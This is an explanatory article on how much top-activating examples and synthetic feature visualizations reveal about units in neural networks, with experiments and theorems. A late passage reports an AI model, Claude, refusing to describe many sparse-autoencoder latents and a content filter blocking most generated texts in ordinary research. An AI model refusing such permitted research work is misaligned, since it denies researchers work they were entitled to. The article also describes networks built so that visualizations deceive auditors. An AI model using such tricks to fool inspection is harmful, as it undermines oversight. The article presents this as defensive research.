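# How much top-activating examples tell people about a feature in a neural network

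## Units, activations and the examples used to interpret them

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. A training procedure, not a programmer, adjusts the numbers that govern this arithmetic until the outputs are good, but it leaves no description of what each part of the network does. A common way to find out is to pick one part, look up the inputs that produce the highest values there, and see what those inputs have in common. If the top nine photographs all show dog snouts, a researcher will probably label that part "dog snouts" and move on to the next.

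Researchers call these inputs *top-activating examples*. They take little computation to find, and anyone can look at them. It is harder to establish how much a person learns about the network by looking at them, and since 2020 researchers have run controlled experiments to measure this.

### Three kinds of unit

A *unit* is any single quantity inside a network that we can measure for each input. Its value for an input $x$ is its *activation*, written $f(x)$. A *feature* is the property of the input that the unit supposedly responds to, although papers on sparse autoencoders (explained below) often call the unit itself a feature.

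In image classifiers the usual unit is a channel. A convolutional network slides many small filters across the picture, and each filter produces a grid of numbers, one for every position, recording how strongly it responded there. To get one number for the whole image, researchers can average over the grid's $H$ rows and $W$ columns:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{W} a_{ij}(x)$$

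In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better Than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) averaged each channel's activations across the image in Inception V1, a much-studied classifier of everyday photographs. The choice to average affects which images rank highest, because a small, intense response in one corner can score lower than a faint response spread over the whole picture.

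A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries a list of numbers for each token through its layers. One part of each layer, the multilayer perceptron, expands this list into a longer one, applies a simple non-linear function to every entry, and compresses the result (Grindrod 2026, *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*). A neuron is one entry of the expanded list. Its activation is the value of that entry for a given token, so a neuron has 64 activations over a passage of 64 tokens.

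A neuron's activation is easy to measure, but it is often hard to name what the neuron responds to. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In Inception V1, one neuron responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Neurons like these, which respond to several apparently unrelated things, are called *polysemantic*.

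One suspected cause of polysemanticity is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. But Bricken and colleagues use a toy case to show that a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Their model has a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, A to D, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron switches on for A alone, the model predicts A's token perfectly and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it switches on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training minimises loss, so it favours the neuron that responds to two features.

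Difficulties of this kind sent researchers looking for units other than neurons, and the most popular candidate has been the latent of a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE). An SAE is a second, auxiliary network. Researchers freeze the original model, collect the vectors of activations $x$ from one of its layers, and train the SAE to rebuild each vector from a much longer list of numbers $z$, nearly all of them zero:

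$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The top line is the encoder. It multiplies $x$ by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned offset, and applies ReLU, which replaces every negative result with zero. The bottom line is the decoder, which adds up the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, each a learned direction, weighted by the entries of $z$. Training penalizes both the difference between $\hat{x}$ and $x$ and large values in $z$. The second penalty pushes most entries of $z$ to zero on any given input. Each entry $z_i$ is the activation of one *latent*. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026), which uses nearly the same pair of equations, describes $z_i$ in a language model as how strongly latent $i$ is active on a given token. The list $z$ is usually many times longer than $x$. For example, Bricken and colleagues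 concentrated on 4,096 latents for a layer of 512 neurons.

Latents can give a good reconstruction without being meaningful. Grindrod compares this to printing every English word on its own sheet of paper and cutting each sheet into ten columns. Many words would share a column, and someone could rebuild the words from a stock of these columns, but the columns would reflect the font and paper and have no bearing on what the words mean. Latents therefore need interpreting, as neurons do, and researchers usually begin with the same kind of evidence for both.

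### Collecting the examples

The procedure varies little between the three kinds of unit.

1. Choose a dataset and run every item in it through the model.
2. Record the unit's activation $f(x)$ for each item. Where the unit has a value at every position or token, either reduce these to one number per item or treat each position as an item of its own.
3. Sort the items by activation and keep the top $k$.
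4. Mark the region of the image or the token where the unit was most active.
5. Look for the common element and write it down as the unit's name.

Borowski and colleagues ranked the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and showed people at most nine strongly activating images per channel. For text, *Autointerpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives* took a 64-token fragment from each of the first 50,000 lines of a web corpus, averaged each latent's activation over each fragment and kept the 20 fragments with the highest averages. It gave five of those 20 to the language model GPT-4, which proposed a name for the latent. Using a language model for this step has become common because there are so many latents to name. The set of SAEs used in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) has 425,984 latents for a single model.

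Some researchers use optimization to generate an image that strongly activates the unit, instead of searching a dataset for one. They then name the unit based on that image, as they would with images from a dataset.

People also still name features by eye. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained an SAE with 8,192 latents on a classifier of aircraft photographs, which divides each photograph into a grid of 49 patches. For each latent, Sharma ranked the patches of the test images and kept the top 50, then selected for inspection the 100 latents whose top patches had the highest average activation. The resulting names include flap track fairings (the pods under a wing that house the flap mechanism), the struts between a biplane's wings, and fuselage windows, with one latent for business jets and another for airliners. These names cover a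 little over one per cent of the latents, and each is based on about one in a thousand of the test patches.

AI companies now also use latents routinely. Anthropic lists SAE features among the practical tools it tried when assessing its model Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it in 2026.

### From a list of examples to a claim about the model

Readers can easily confuse three separate claims: that the top patches for a latent all show landing gear, that the latent detects landing gear, and that the classifier recognizes aircraft by their landing gear. Evidence for one may provide little support for the next.

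The *ranking claim* is that these inputs score highest. Sorting the activations is enough to verify it, but only for one dataset and one scoring method. Different images could rank highest in another collection of photographs.

The *detection claim* is that the unit's activation is high when a certain property is present and low when it is absent. This covers every input, including the great majority that nobody looked at. The top examples can fit more than one detection claim. For instance, the dominant pattern in one of Sharma's latents is rear landing gear, with some activity around the engines, and according to Sharma it appears exclusively on the Boeing 737. This could be a landing-gear latent or a Boeing 737 latent. Landing gear on other aircraft would help to decide, but the top fifty patches contain none.

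Grindrod gives a similar case from text. In the opening of *Moby Dick*, where the narrator speaks of growing grim about the mouth, the word "growing" weakly activates a latent that a language model had labelled as physical actions involving force or effort, although growing grim takes no effort. Grindrod went back to the top examples, found phrases about knees flexing and nostrils flaring, and concluded that the latent probably responds to verbs whose subject or object is a body part. Both labels fit the top examples fairly well, and the difference became clear only from the *Moby Dick* example, which activated the latent at about 8 per cent of its maximum.

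The *use claim* is that the model relies on the property in producing its output. Reading activations cannot establish this, however many inputs the researcher checks, because researchers may be able to read a property from a layer even if later layers don't use it. SAE latents add a further gap, because the original model never computes $z$. The evidence has to come from intervention. Sharma notes that visually coherent top examples may not establish causal influence. To test for it, Sharma set a latent to zero, decoded the altered list of latent values back into the classifier's own activations and let the computation run on, with a randomly chosen latent as the control. Sharma also blurred the corresponding patch of the photograph, which tests whether that region matters to the classifier by any route, not only through this latent.

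A successful intervention supports only part of the use claim. If zeroing the "landing gear" latent lowers the score for the right aircraft, the latent contributed to that score. This does not show that it contributed information about landing gear, because the intervention did not test the detection claim.

Bricken and colleagues treated a latent's activations and its effects separately when they set out what a useful decomposition requires. Researchers should be able to interpret when the latent is active across a diverse dataset, which may include inputs made up to test the interpretation. They should also be able to interpret how changing the latent affects later layers, and the two interpretations should agree. Agreement would be informative because SAEs are trained without regard to those later effects.

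Researchers vary in how cautiously they interpret latents. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* remarks in passing that researchers commonly interpret them as features the model uses in its computation. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) is more careful, treating automatically generated names as hypotheses and checking them against held-out examples, altered prompts and causal tests.

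### What it means for examples to inform a person

A person learns about a unit from its top-activating examples if seeing them improves the person's predictions of the unit's activation on new inputs. Recognizing examples they have already seen does not count, and neither does a correct prediction they would have made without the examples.

The idea goes back to a proposal for evaluating explanations in general. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that the field largely judged interpretability by the principle of "you'll know it when you see it". They suggested experiments instead, including *forward simulation*, in which a person receives an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. The score is how well the person's predictions match the model's outputs.

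Researchers have since run the test in many forms. Hase and Bansal, in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), saw a serious need for agreement on procedure and added a version in which people predict what the model will do with an edited input. Borowski and colleagues asked people to predict a channel's activation instead of the model's final answer.

People can't read a channel's activation off an image as a number, so Borowski and colleagues used a *two-alternative forced choice*. The participant sees reference images, which serve as the explanation, and two new query images, and must pick the query image that activates the channel strongly over the one that activates it weakly. (Doshi-Velez and Kim use "binary forced choice" for a different task, choosing the better of two explanations.) Scores should be compared with a chance level of 50 per cent, which is what a participant who learns nothing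 from the references and has no other clue will get on average. Over 20 trials, a participant who guesses throughout has about a 13 per cent chance of getting 13 or more right. Borowski and colleagues also included trials with no reference images, which show how well people do with the query images alone.

Participants choose which of two images activates the unit more, and this can be easy when the researchers draw the images from opposite ends of the activation ranking. A participant who does well may still not know how the unit responds to images from the middle.

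Asking people whether they understand the unit would measure only how well they think they understand it, although it would be simpler. People who see a row of similar photographs can feel sure they understand the unit even if the similarity they noticed is not the one that activates it.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured, in the same people, how well they could predict a simulated AI and how well they felt they understood it. Two hundred participants learned to predict how the AI would sort curves into two classes, using heatmaps that marked the decisive stretch of each curve either exactly or displaced by a set amount. When the heatmap overlapped that stretch by only 70 or 55 per cent, average accuracy was 54 and 53 per cent, barely above chance. Yet 40 and 37 per cent of the participants in those groups agreed that they understood how the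 AI worked. Across the four levels of overlap, participants' ratings correlated strongly with one another but at .24 at most with accuracy. The study used heatmaps rather than top-activating examples, so its figures do not carry over directly.

The same experiment measured prediction separately from naming, which is what researchers do with top-activating examples. Of the 23 people who saw fully correct heatmaps and predicted at least 16 of 20 cases correctly, 12 could state the rule that decided the class, 9 stated a wrong rule, and 2 reported no pattern.

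## How synthetic visualizations are made and how they can mislead

*Activation maximization* means generating an image for a unit instead of searching a dataset for one. The resulting image is a synthetic visualization, which most papers call a "feature visualization".

### Following the gradient

Training a neural network uses calculus to compute whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, then adjusts the weight to reduce the error. Activation maximization keeps the weights fixed and uses the same method to adjust an image's pixels so that they increase a feature's activation.

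1. Fill an image $x$ with random noise.
2. Run it through the network and read the unit's activation $f(x)$.
3. Compute the gradient $\nabla_x f(x)$, which gives, for each pixel, how fast the activation would rise if that pixel's value increased.
4. Move all the pixels a small step in that direction.
5. Repeat until the activation stops rising.

With $\eta$ for the size of the step, each round does this:

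$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,\nabla_x f(x_t)$$

A survey, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), credits the idea to Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. They had considered top-activating examples and saw difficulties with them. A researcher has to decide how many examples to keep and how to combine them, and often can't tell by inspection which part of an input raised the activation. They proposed to look for the best possible input instead. Larger pixel values could push the activation up indefinitely, so they held the overall size of the image, $\lVert x \rVert$, at the average $\rho$ for the dataset:

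$$x^* = \arg\max_{\lVert x\rVert = \rho} f(x)$$

Their networks were small, and the images were 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits and 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural scenes. They ran the procedure from nine random starting images per unit, and most starts led to roughly the same pattern. This surprised them, because a unit several layers deep could easily have many separate peaks. If this result held in general, a single image would largely characterize a unit.

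### Why the raw result looks like noise

Plain gradient ascent fails in larger networks trained on photographs. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) tried it on Inception V1 and got images full of fine, meaningless speckle that still activated the unit strongly. Tuning the step size did not help. The speckle seems closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier give a wrong answer. Very few of the possible arrangements of pixels look like a photograph, and training does nothing to keep a unit's activation low on the rest.

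The architecture contributes too. Many layers shrink the grid of positions by skipping some or merging neighbours. When the gradient passes back through such a layer, it becomes stronger at some pixels than at their neighbours, in a checkerboard pattern. Olah and colleagues thought this was an important part of the cause but did not claim to understand it fully.

To get a recognizable image, researchers add a *regularizer* $R(x)$, a penalty that grows as the image becomes less natural, with a weight $\lambda$:

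$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \big[\, f(x) - \lambda R(x) \,\big]$$

Nobody has a formula for how natural an image is, so work on the method has largely been a search for substitutes. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several because earlier images had been hard to recognize. A simple choice for $R$ is the total difference between neighbouring pixels, which is large for speckle. Blurring the image slightly at every step has a similar effect. Both also suppress sharp edges, which the unit may respond to.

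Random transformations instead shift, rotate or rescale the image by a small random amount before each step, so that the image has to activate the unit on average over all these versions. Moving the image by a few pixels removes the effect of speckle, which depends on exact alignment with the network's grid, but not the effect of a large shape. Olah and colleagues used shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to five degrees and size changes of up to five per cent, over 2,560 steps.

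They also stored the image as a sum of waves, from broad gradations to fine ripples, instead of as a grid of pixels. They then scaled the waves to have equal energy and removed the usual correlations between colours. The same images still maximize the activation, but the direction in which the activation rises fastest is different, and following it produces less speckle. They could not tell whether this only speeds up the search or also changes where it ends.

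A *diversity term* deals with another problem, which is that optimization usually yields one image per unit even when quite different images would activate it. The program optimizes several images together and penalizes their similarity. For each image $a$, it computes a table $G_a$ recording which pairs of channels in a layer are active in the same places. It then adds this term to the objective:

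$$C = -\sum_{a}\sum_{b\neq a} \cos\big(\mathrm{vec}(G_a),\, \mathrm{vec}(G_b)\big)$$

where $\mathrm{vec}$ writes a table out as one long list and the cosine is 1 for two lists that point the same way. In one case the ordinary visualization showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested a unit for the tops of dogs' heads. With the diversity term, some of the images had no eyes and one had upward curves, so Olah and colleagues revised the label to fur texture. Photographs from the dataset broadly agreed, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

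The strongest remedy is a learned prior. Researchers train a second network to turn short lists of numbers into realistic images, then search over those lists instead of pixels. The results can look almost like photographs.

By 2023 the 2017 recipe no longer worked on the newest classifiers. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, found that its images for a vision transformer, a type of network that has replaced convolutions in many systems, had far more energy in fine ripples than photographs have. Their method, MACO, uses the fact that each wave in an image has a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its crests fall). People recognize objects mainly by phase. MACO therefore fixes every magnitude at the average $r$ over a set of natural images $\mathcal{D}$ and optimizes only the phases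 $\varphi$:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[f\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big], \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\,|\mathcal{F}(x)|$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ converts an image to waves, $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ converts it back, and $\tau$ is a random transformation. The method needs no $\lambda$ and uses only two kinds of transformation, random crops and added noise. Its images scored as more natural on the researchers' measures, and people who saw them were better at judging which of two partly covered photographs would activate a unit more.

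### Causes, correlates and the regularizer's share

The main argument for synthesis, as Olah and colleagues put it, is that optimization separates what causes the behaviour from what merely accompanies the causes. Photographs contain correlated properties, so Sharma's top patches, for instance, could not separate landing gear from the Boeing 737 it belonged to. Optimization does not favour drawing the rest of the plane unless that raises the activation.

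This reasoning holds best without a regularizer, when everything in the image is there because it raised the activation. But such an image is mostly speckle. The speckle activates the unit but doesn't occur in photographs, so it can't be what activates the unit in the network's ordinary work. Adding a regularizer makes the image more relevant to that work but also introduces content that comes from the regularizer rather than the unit. Olah and colleagues describe a spectrum from unregularized optimization to dataset examples. Optimizing for diversity can itself add unrelated details, such as eyes. With a learned prior, a viewer can no longer tell which parts of a realistic image reflect the unit and which reflect the image generator.

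Fel and colleagues designed MACO partly to avoid that last problem, but it fixes half the numbers that describe the image in advance, taking them from the average photograph. They measured how much MACO's parts limit the score for a class by removing them one after another while maximizing that score. Without the random crops, the score rose from about 5 to 8.2, and without the added noise as well, it rose to 11.7. The images became less like real photographs of the class at each step. They acknowledge that a visualization may need to depart from the statistics of natural images to reveal something informative, such as a misleading cue that the network has learned to use.

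### A network built to produce misleading images

A realistic-looking visualization could still misrepresent the unit. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, call a visualization method unreliable if someone can change a unit's visualization without changing how the unit behaves on relevant test data. They built networks in which they had done this.

Their first construction, the *fooling circuit*, starts with two units from the last layer of Inception V1. Unit $F$ responds to feathers and unit $D$ to donuts. The researchers trained an extra classifier $E$ to output 1 for a natural image and 0 for a synthetic one, including the half-finished images that appear during optimization. This is an easy task, and $E$ was right on 99.49 per cent of held-out images. They connected the three through two intermediate units, $B$ and $C$, to a new unit $A$. With $k$ a very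 large number, the wiring amounts to this:

$$B = \mathrm{ReLU}(D - kE), \qquad C = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(F - k(1-E)\big), \qquad A = B + C$$

For a photograph, $E = 1$, so $B$ is zero and $A$ has the same activation as the feather unit. During optimization, $E = 0$, so $C$ is zero and $A$ has the same activation as the donut unit. A visualization of $A$ therefore shows a donut, even though in photographs $A$ responds to feathers and not to donuts.

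Geirhos and colleagues repeated the circuit for every unit in the last layer, so that each had the visualization of another unit. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. They could also make the visualizations show any picture they liked, such as the *Mona Lisa*, by replacing $D$ with a filter set by hand.

The second construction needs no classifier. It adds a term to each unit in one layer of another network, ResNet-50. The term stays at zero until the unit's activation exceeds what natural images produce. Optimized images push the activation well past that level, so the added term determines what they look like. All 512 units in the layer then had nearly the same visualization, and the network's accuracy did not change. The method depends on optimization reaching much higher activations than natural images do, which was already the case in the original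 network.

This kind of attack requires control of the network, which Geirhos and colleagues concede may be rare. It matters most when an auditor uses visualizations to inspect a model that someone else trained. One later method alters visualizations by fine-tuning (training a finished network a little further), so it needs no added circuit. Another changes a unit's top-activating photographs but not its visualization, so comparing the two kinds of evidence isn't a complete safeguard.

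### How an unmodified network processes the images

The fooling circuit works by sending photographs and synthetic images along different paths. Geirhos and colleagues checked whether something similar happens in an ordinary Inception V1. They used units in the last layer because each one stands for a known class, so it is clear what the unit should respond to.

If a network recognizes cats partly through units for ears and paws, a good visualization of its cat unit should activate the same intermediate units as photographs of cats do. At every layer, the researchers correlated the activations from different images and converted the results to a scale on which 1 meant that a visualization resembled photographs of its class as closely as those photographs resemble one another, and 0 meant that it resembled them no more than photographs of another class do. The scores were close to 0 through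 roughly the first two thirds of the layers, where the activations for photographs of cats were about as similar to those for visualizations of cats as to those for photographs of pizza. The scores rose only in the last third.

A mismatch in the earliest layers would be harmless, since a visualization can have odd colours and textures and still show the right object. A mismatch in the middle layers is more serious, because Olah and colleagues describe those layers as responding to parts of objects. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that visualizations do not explain how the network processes natural images. That is a fair warning against inferring the network's intermediate steps from a visualization, but the check did not test whether people would give the unit the wrong name. It also covered only one visualization method and the class units of one network. Top-activating photographs pass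 the check automatically, because they are natural images.

### What the highest point reveals about the rest

Better optimization would not necessarily solve the problem, because even a perfect visualization shows only the input with the highest activation. Geirhos and colleagues asked what a user could deduce from such a visualization. In their setting, an image is a list of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, and activations also lie between 0 and 1. The user receives the exact inputs with the highest and lowest activations, along with the activation values, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$. The user may then apply any rule $D$ to this information to predict the activation for every other input.

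One rule ignores the images and always predicts the midpoint between the two values. Its error can never exceed half the range. The theorem shows that no rule is guaranteed to do better. For every rule $D$ and every function $f$ in a given class, the class contains another function $f'$ with the same visualizations for which

$$\max_x \,\big| f'(x) - D(x) \big| \;\geq\; \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

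This holds if the user knows nothing about the function, and also if the user knows that it is a neural network, that it is a network trained to minimize its error on data, or that it is monotonic. A second theorem shows that in these cases the user cannot even be sure whether a new input's activation is closer to the top or the bottom of the range.

A two-pixel image shows why. Let the activation be $f(x_1, x_2) = w x_1 + (1-w) x_2$, with $w$ somewhere between 0 and 1. For any such $w$, the activation is highest when both pixels are white and lowest when both are black. An image with only the first pixel white has activation $w$, which could be 0.01 or 0.99, but the visualizations of the highest and lowest activations are the same in either case. With a single pixel, the two extremes would determine the whole line, and this is one of the few cases in which the researchers could prove that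 visualization is reliable. Visualization is also partly reliable when the user knows that the function can change only slowly from one input to the next, because the user can then at least tell whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

The theorem concerns guarantees, so it covers the worst case. It shows that the class contains a misleading function, but not how often training produces one. The error it considers is the largest over all inputs, including noise patterns that nobody would ask about. Only experiments can show how visualizations perform on trained networks. In an experiment by Borowski and colleagues, people predicted activations better from photographs than from synthetic images. But Geirhos and colleagues point out that the theorem's argument also applies to top-activating dataset examples, such as photographs, provided that the examples leave enough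 different functions possible. They recommend using visualizations to form hypotheses, not to confirm them.

### Generating text for a language model

Gradient ascent does not carry over directly to text because a token can't be changed slightly, the way a pixel can be made slightly brighter. Some researchers therefore search for text by swapping tokens and keeping the swaps that raise the activation. In November 2026, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues instead trained a language model to write the text, in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*.

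The target is a direction $v$ among the activations that a language model carries from layer to layer. An SAE latent has such a direction, namely its row of weights in the encoder. The researchers scored a text $x$ by how closely the activations $h_t(x)$ at any of its tokens align with $v$:

$$s(v, x) = \max_t \; \cos\big(v,\, h_t(x)\big)$$

They copied an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, and trained the copy on eight million pairs of directions and texts. They then trained it further by reinforcement learning, using the score computed by the unchanged original model as the reward. Anyone can check a generated text by running it through the original model. The generator keeps the text natural, as a learned prior does for images, and another language model rated its text slightly more probable than the human-written passages it was imitating.

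The generator was good at producing strong activation. When the target was the model's activation at a point in an unseen document, the best of eight generated texts reached an average cosine of 0.82, after subtracting the part that all activations share. The best passage in a corpus of ten million tokens reached 0.57, and searches by token swapping reached about 0.39 on a smaller set of targets. For SAE latents, the best of eight texts activated the latent 89 per cent of the time and exceeded the highest activation in the corpus 31 per cent of the time. The success rate was 62 per cent for the rarest quarter of latents.

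A language model acting as a judge also recognized concepts more often from generated texts than from corpus passages. The researchers built directions for 334 known concepts by subtracting the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. For each direction, the judge saw eight texts and picked the concept from ten candidates. It was right 96 per cent of the time with generated texts and 61 per cent with corpus passages. One of the failures shows that generated text has incidental content too. For the concept of structured lists, every generated text was a list, but the items were political, and the judge based its answer on the politics.

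Generated examples were worse than corpus examples for describing SAE latents. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 wrote a description of each latent from 16 examples, then used it to sort unseen corpus passages into those that activate the latent and those that do not. Descriptions from corpus passages scored 0.810 and descriptions from generated text 0.680, where chance is 0.5. Almost all of the loss came from missed passages. With descriptions from generated text, the model recognized only 38 per cent of the activating passages, against 71 per cent with descriptions from corpus text, but it correctly rejected 99 per cent of the non-activating passages, against 91 per cent. The descriptions from generated text were too narrow, and the model missed more passages with them even among those with the strongest activations.

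De Schamphelaere and colleagues suspect that the generated texts vary too little, since the reward favours the single best-aligned text and the generator tends to keep producing the same kind. Choosing the 16 most varied texts instead of the 16 strongest raised the score only to 0.694, but no selection could recover a latent's other facets if all the generated texts show the same one. The comparison also favoured the corpus, because its passages gave Claude nearly twice as much text to read and the test passages came from the same kind of source.

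Refusals complicate the comparison further. Claude declined to describe 56 of the 512 latents when given generated examples and 6 when given corpus examples. In the rarest quarter, it declined 31 of 128 with generated examples and none with corpus examples. The score of 0.680 therefore excludes many of the latents that were hardest to activate, and it drops to 0.660 if each refusal counts as a guess. In a trial run of the concept test, a content filter also blocked 66 per cent of the sets of eight generated texts before Claude could judge them, so the researchers switched to an OpenAI model for that test, which blocked none.

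## Can people recognize another strongly activating image?

The theorem about visualizations shows that examples can mislead, but it doesn't show how much examples tell people about an ordinary trained network. Borowski and colleagues ran the first experiments on this question for intermediate layers in 2020.

### One trial

Each participant sees nine reference images that strongly activate one channel of Inception V1 on one side of a screen, and nine that activate it least on the other. Between them are two new photographs, the query images, and the participant must pick the one that also activates the channel strongly. Participants sit in a darkened room, 60 centimetres from the screen, with their chin on a rest.

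The participant answers by clicking 1, 2 or 3 next to one of the two photographs, so a single click records both the choice and the participant's confidence. There is no time limit. After the click, a green frame marks the correct photograph, and the next trial shows a different channel.

The references were either all photographs or all synthetic images. The researchers made the synthetic ones with Olah and colleagues' 2017 method, reversing the optimization to get the minimally activating images. The queries were always photographs. Out of 50,000 photographs ranked by activation, the weakly activating query came from the lowest 20 and the strongly activating one ranked between 91st and 110th from the top. Different participants saw different photographs for the same channel, so the results do not depend on a few pictures.

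Occasionally one of the queries was a copy of a reference image, which made the answer obvious. These trials checked that people were paying attention, and the participants in the first experiment missed only 2 of 180.

### Photographs against synthetic images

Experiment I had ten participants, all familiar with convolutional networks. Each judged 45 channels from across the network under three conditions: with photographs as references, with synthetic images as references, and with no references. They chose correctly 92 per cent of the time with photographs and 82 per cent with synthetic images. Without references they scored close to the chance level of 50 per cent, so the query images alone were not enough to identify the correct answer.

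When participants answered correctly, they also took about 3.7 seconds less on average with photographs than with synthetic images, and they chose the highest confidence rating much more often.

Experiment II, with 23 participants and 80 channels, varied the number and kind of references. Some trials showed only one strongly activating image, as many publications do when they present a unit.

| Experiment | References | Correct with photographs | Correct with synthetic images |
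|---|---|---|---|
| I | nine strongest and nine weakest | 92% | 82% |
| II | nine strongest and nine weakest | 91% | 72% |
| II | one strongest | 73% | 64% |

Because guessing gives 50 per cent, these percentages make people look better informed than they were. Suppose a participant knows the answer on a share $k$ of the trials and guesses on the rest. The expected score is then

$$p = k + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-k), \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = 2p - 1$$

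By this calculation, a score of 92 per cent corresponds to knowing the answer 84 per cent of the time, and a score of 64 per cent to knowing it only 28 per cent of the time. The conversion is rough because real participants have partial hunches, but it shows how little they learned from a single synthetic image.

When people saw all 18 references, the score for photographs was nearly the same in both experiments, but the score for synthetic images fell by ten points. The two experiments had different participants and mostly different channels. The advantage of photographs is therefore well supported, but its size is less certain.

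### Experts, hand-picked channels and difficult channels

Ten of the participants in Experiment II were experts, who at least knew about convolutional networks. The other thirteen were lay people, who were told the task was to find a computer program's "favorite" image. Borowski and colleagues had expected the experts to do better, but found no significant difference (p = 0.44). They had also wondered whether computational neuroscientists, who often work with images optimized to excite an animal's neurons, would do better than machine-learning researchers, but the two groups scored very similarly. The groups were too small to rule out a modest difference, but the task clearly did not require expertise, so later studies could recruit large numbers of people online.

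Another worry was that published visualizations come from unusually clear channels, so Experiment I included nine channels that the researchers had hand-picked because they looked interpretable, most of them from a selection by Olah and colleagues. Participants did slightly better on these than on the 36 random channels, but the difference was significant only when the researchers combined the results for photographs and synthetic images (p = 0.035). Selection probably helps a little, but people also did well on the random channels.

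Individual channels varied much more. Some were easy with both kinds of reference, typically because the images shared a clear object part or shape. For one channel, only four of the ten participants answered correctly with synthetic references, but nine did with photographs. For another, the reverse was true. Difficult channels tended to have very diverse references, or references that shared an element matching no ordinary concept. Sometimes the decisive detail was small, such as an eye. In other cases, a query resembled both the strongest and the weakest references in different ways.

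The researchers say they were often surprised when participants found the right image, and could not tell how the participants had done it. People can therefore choose correctly without having a description that could serve as the unit's name. They may be comparing colours, textures and layout without settling on any single property.

### What the weakest images add

The experiments suggest that researchers who name a unit from its strongest examples alone miss useful information. People tended to score higher when they also saw the minimally activating images, and when they saw nine references instead of one. Both changes helped more with photographs than with synthetic images.

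Several participants explained that if one query obviously belonged with the weakest images, the other had to be the answer. Three people said these images were important to their decisions.

This makes the weakest images helpful in two ways. They can narrow down the property that activates the unit. If the strongest images all show dogs on grass and the weakest show cats on grass, the grass is probably irrelevant. They also let people answer by elimination, without knowing what activates the unit. Elimination doesn't help with an ordinary photograph that resembles neither group. A score from trials with both kinds of reference is therefore a generous estimate of what people learn from the strongest examples alone.

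### How intuitive people found the synthetic images

Before the main trials, Borowski and colleagues showed participants the synthetic images for three channels next to photographs that strongly activated the same channels. Participants rated how intuitive the synthetic images were as an explanation of the photographs, on a slider from −100 to +100. The average rating was about neutral and individual ratings varied widely, even though the researchers had picked these channels for their clarity.

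Participants in Experiment II gave the ratings again at the end. Practice made little difference, since the average rose significantly for only one of the three channels. In conversations afterwards, a few people said the synthetic images were exhausting to interpret, and four said their first gut feeling was more reliable than careful study. So a researcher who finds a visualization intuitive cannot assume that a colleague will.

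### Nine networks and 1,900 participants

All of this concerned one network from 2014. There were reasons to hope that newer networks would be easier to interpret. A larger network has more units, so it might not need to pack several features into each one. Networks trained on more data also tend to make decisions more like people's, possibly because they rely on the same properties of the image as people do.

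Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this with more than 1,900 people recruited online. They chose nine networks, including two vision transformers. The networks ranged in size from Inception V1, with 6.8 million adjustable numbers, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. For two of the designs, they compared a version trained on about a million ImageNet photographs with one trained first on a collection of 400 million samples.

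The trials followed the earlier design, with nine references on each side and two photographs in the middle. The strongly activating query now ranked just below the references, within the top 200 of roughly a million photographs. Each participant completed 40 real trials and five obvious ones to check attention, and 30 people judged each of the 767 randomly chosen units.

People shown photographs as references were right about 80 per cent of the time, whichever network the units came from. Most differences between networks were not statistically significant, and people did slightly worse on units from ConvNeXt and the vision transformers than on those from Inception V1. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60 to 85 per cent, but units from the more accurate networks were no easier to predict. The researchers designed the study to detect a difference of ten percentage points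 between two networks, so it could have missed smaller ones, but it does rule out a large gain in clarity from scale alone.

Inception V1 was among the nine networks, so newer networks do not explain the fall from 92 per cent in the laboratory to about 80 per cent online. The online study used different units, photographs and participants, who did short paid tasks without an experimenter present. Zimmermann and colleagues kept only responses from people who passed checks for attention and understanding, which left 76,000 of about 133,000. Without this screening, the online score would presumably have been lower.

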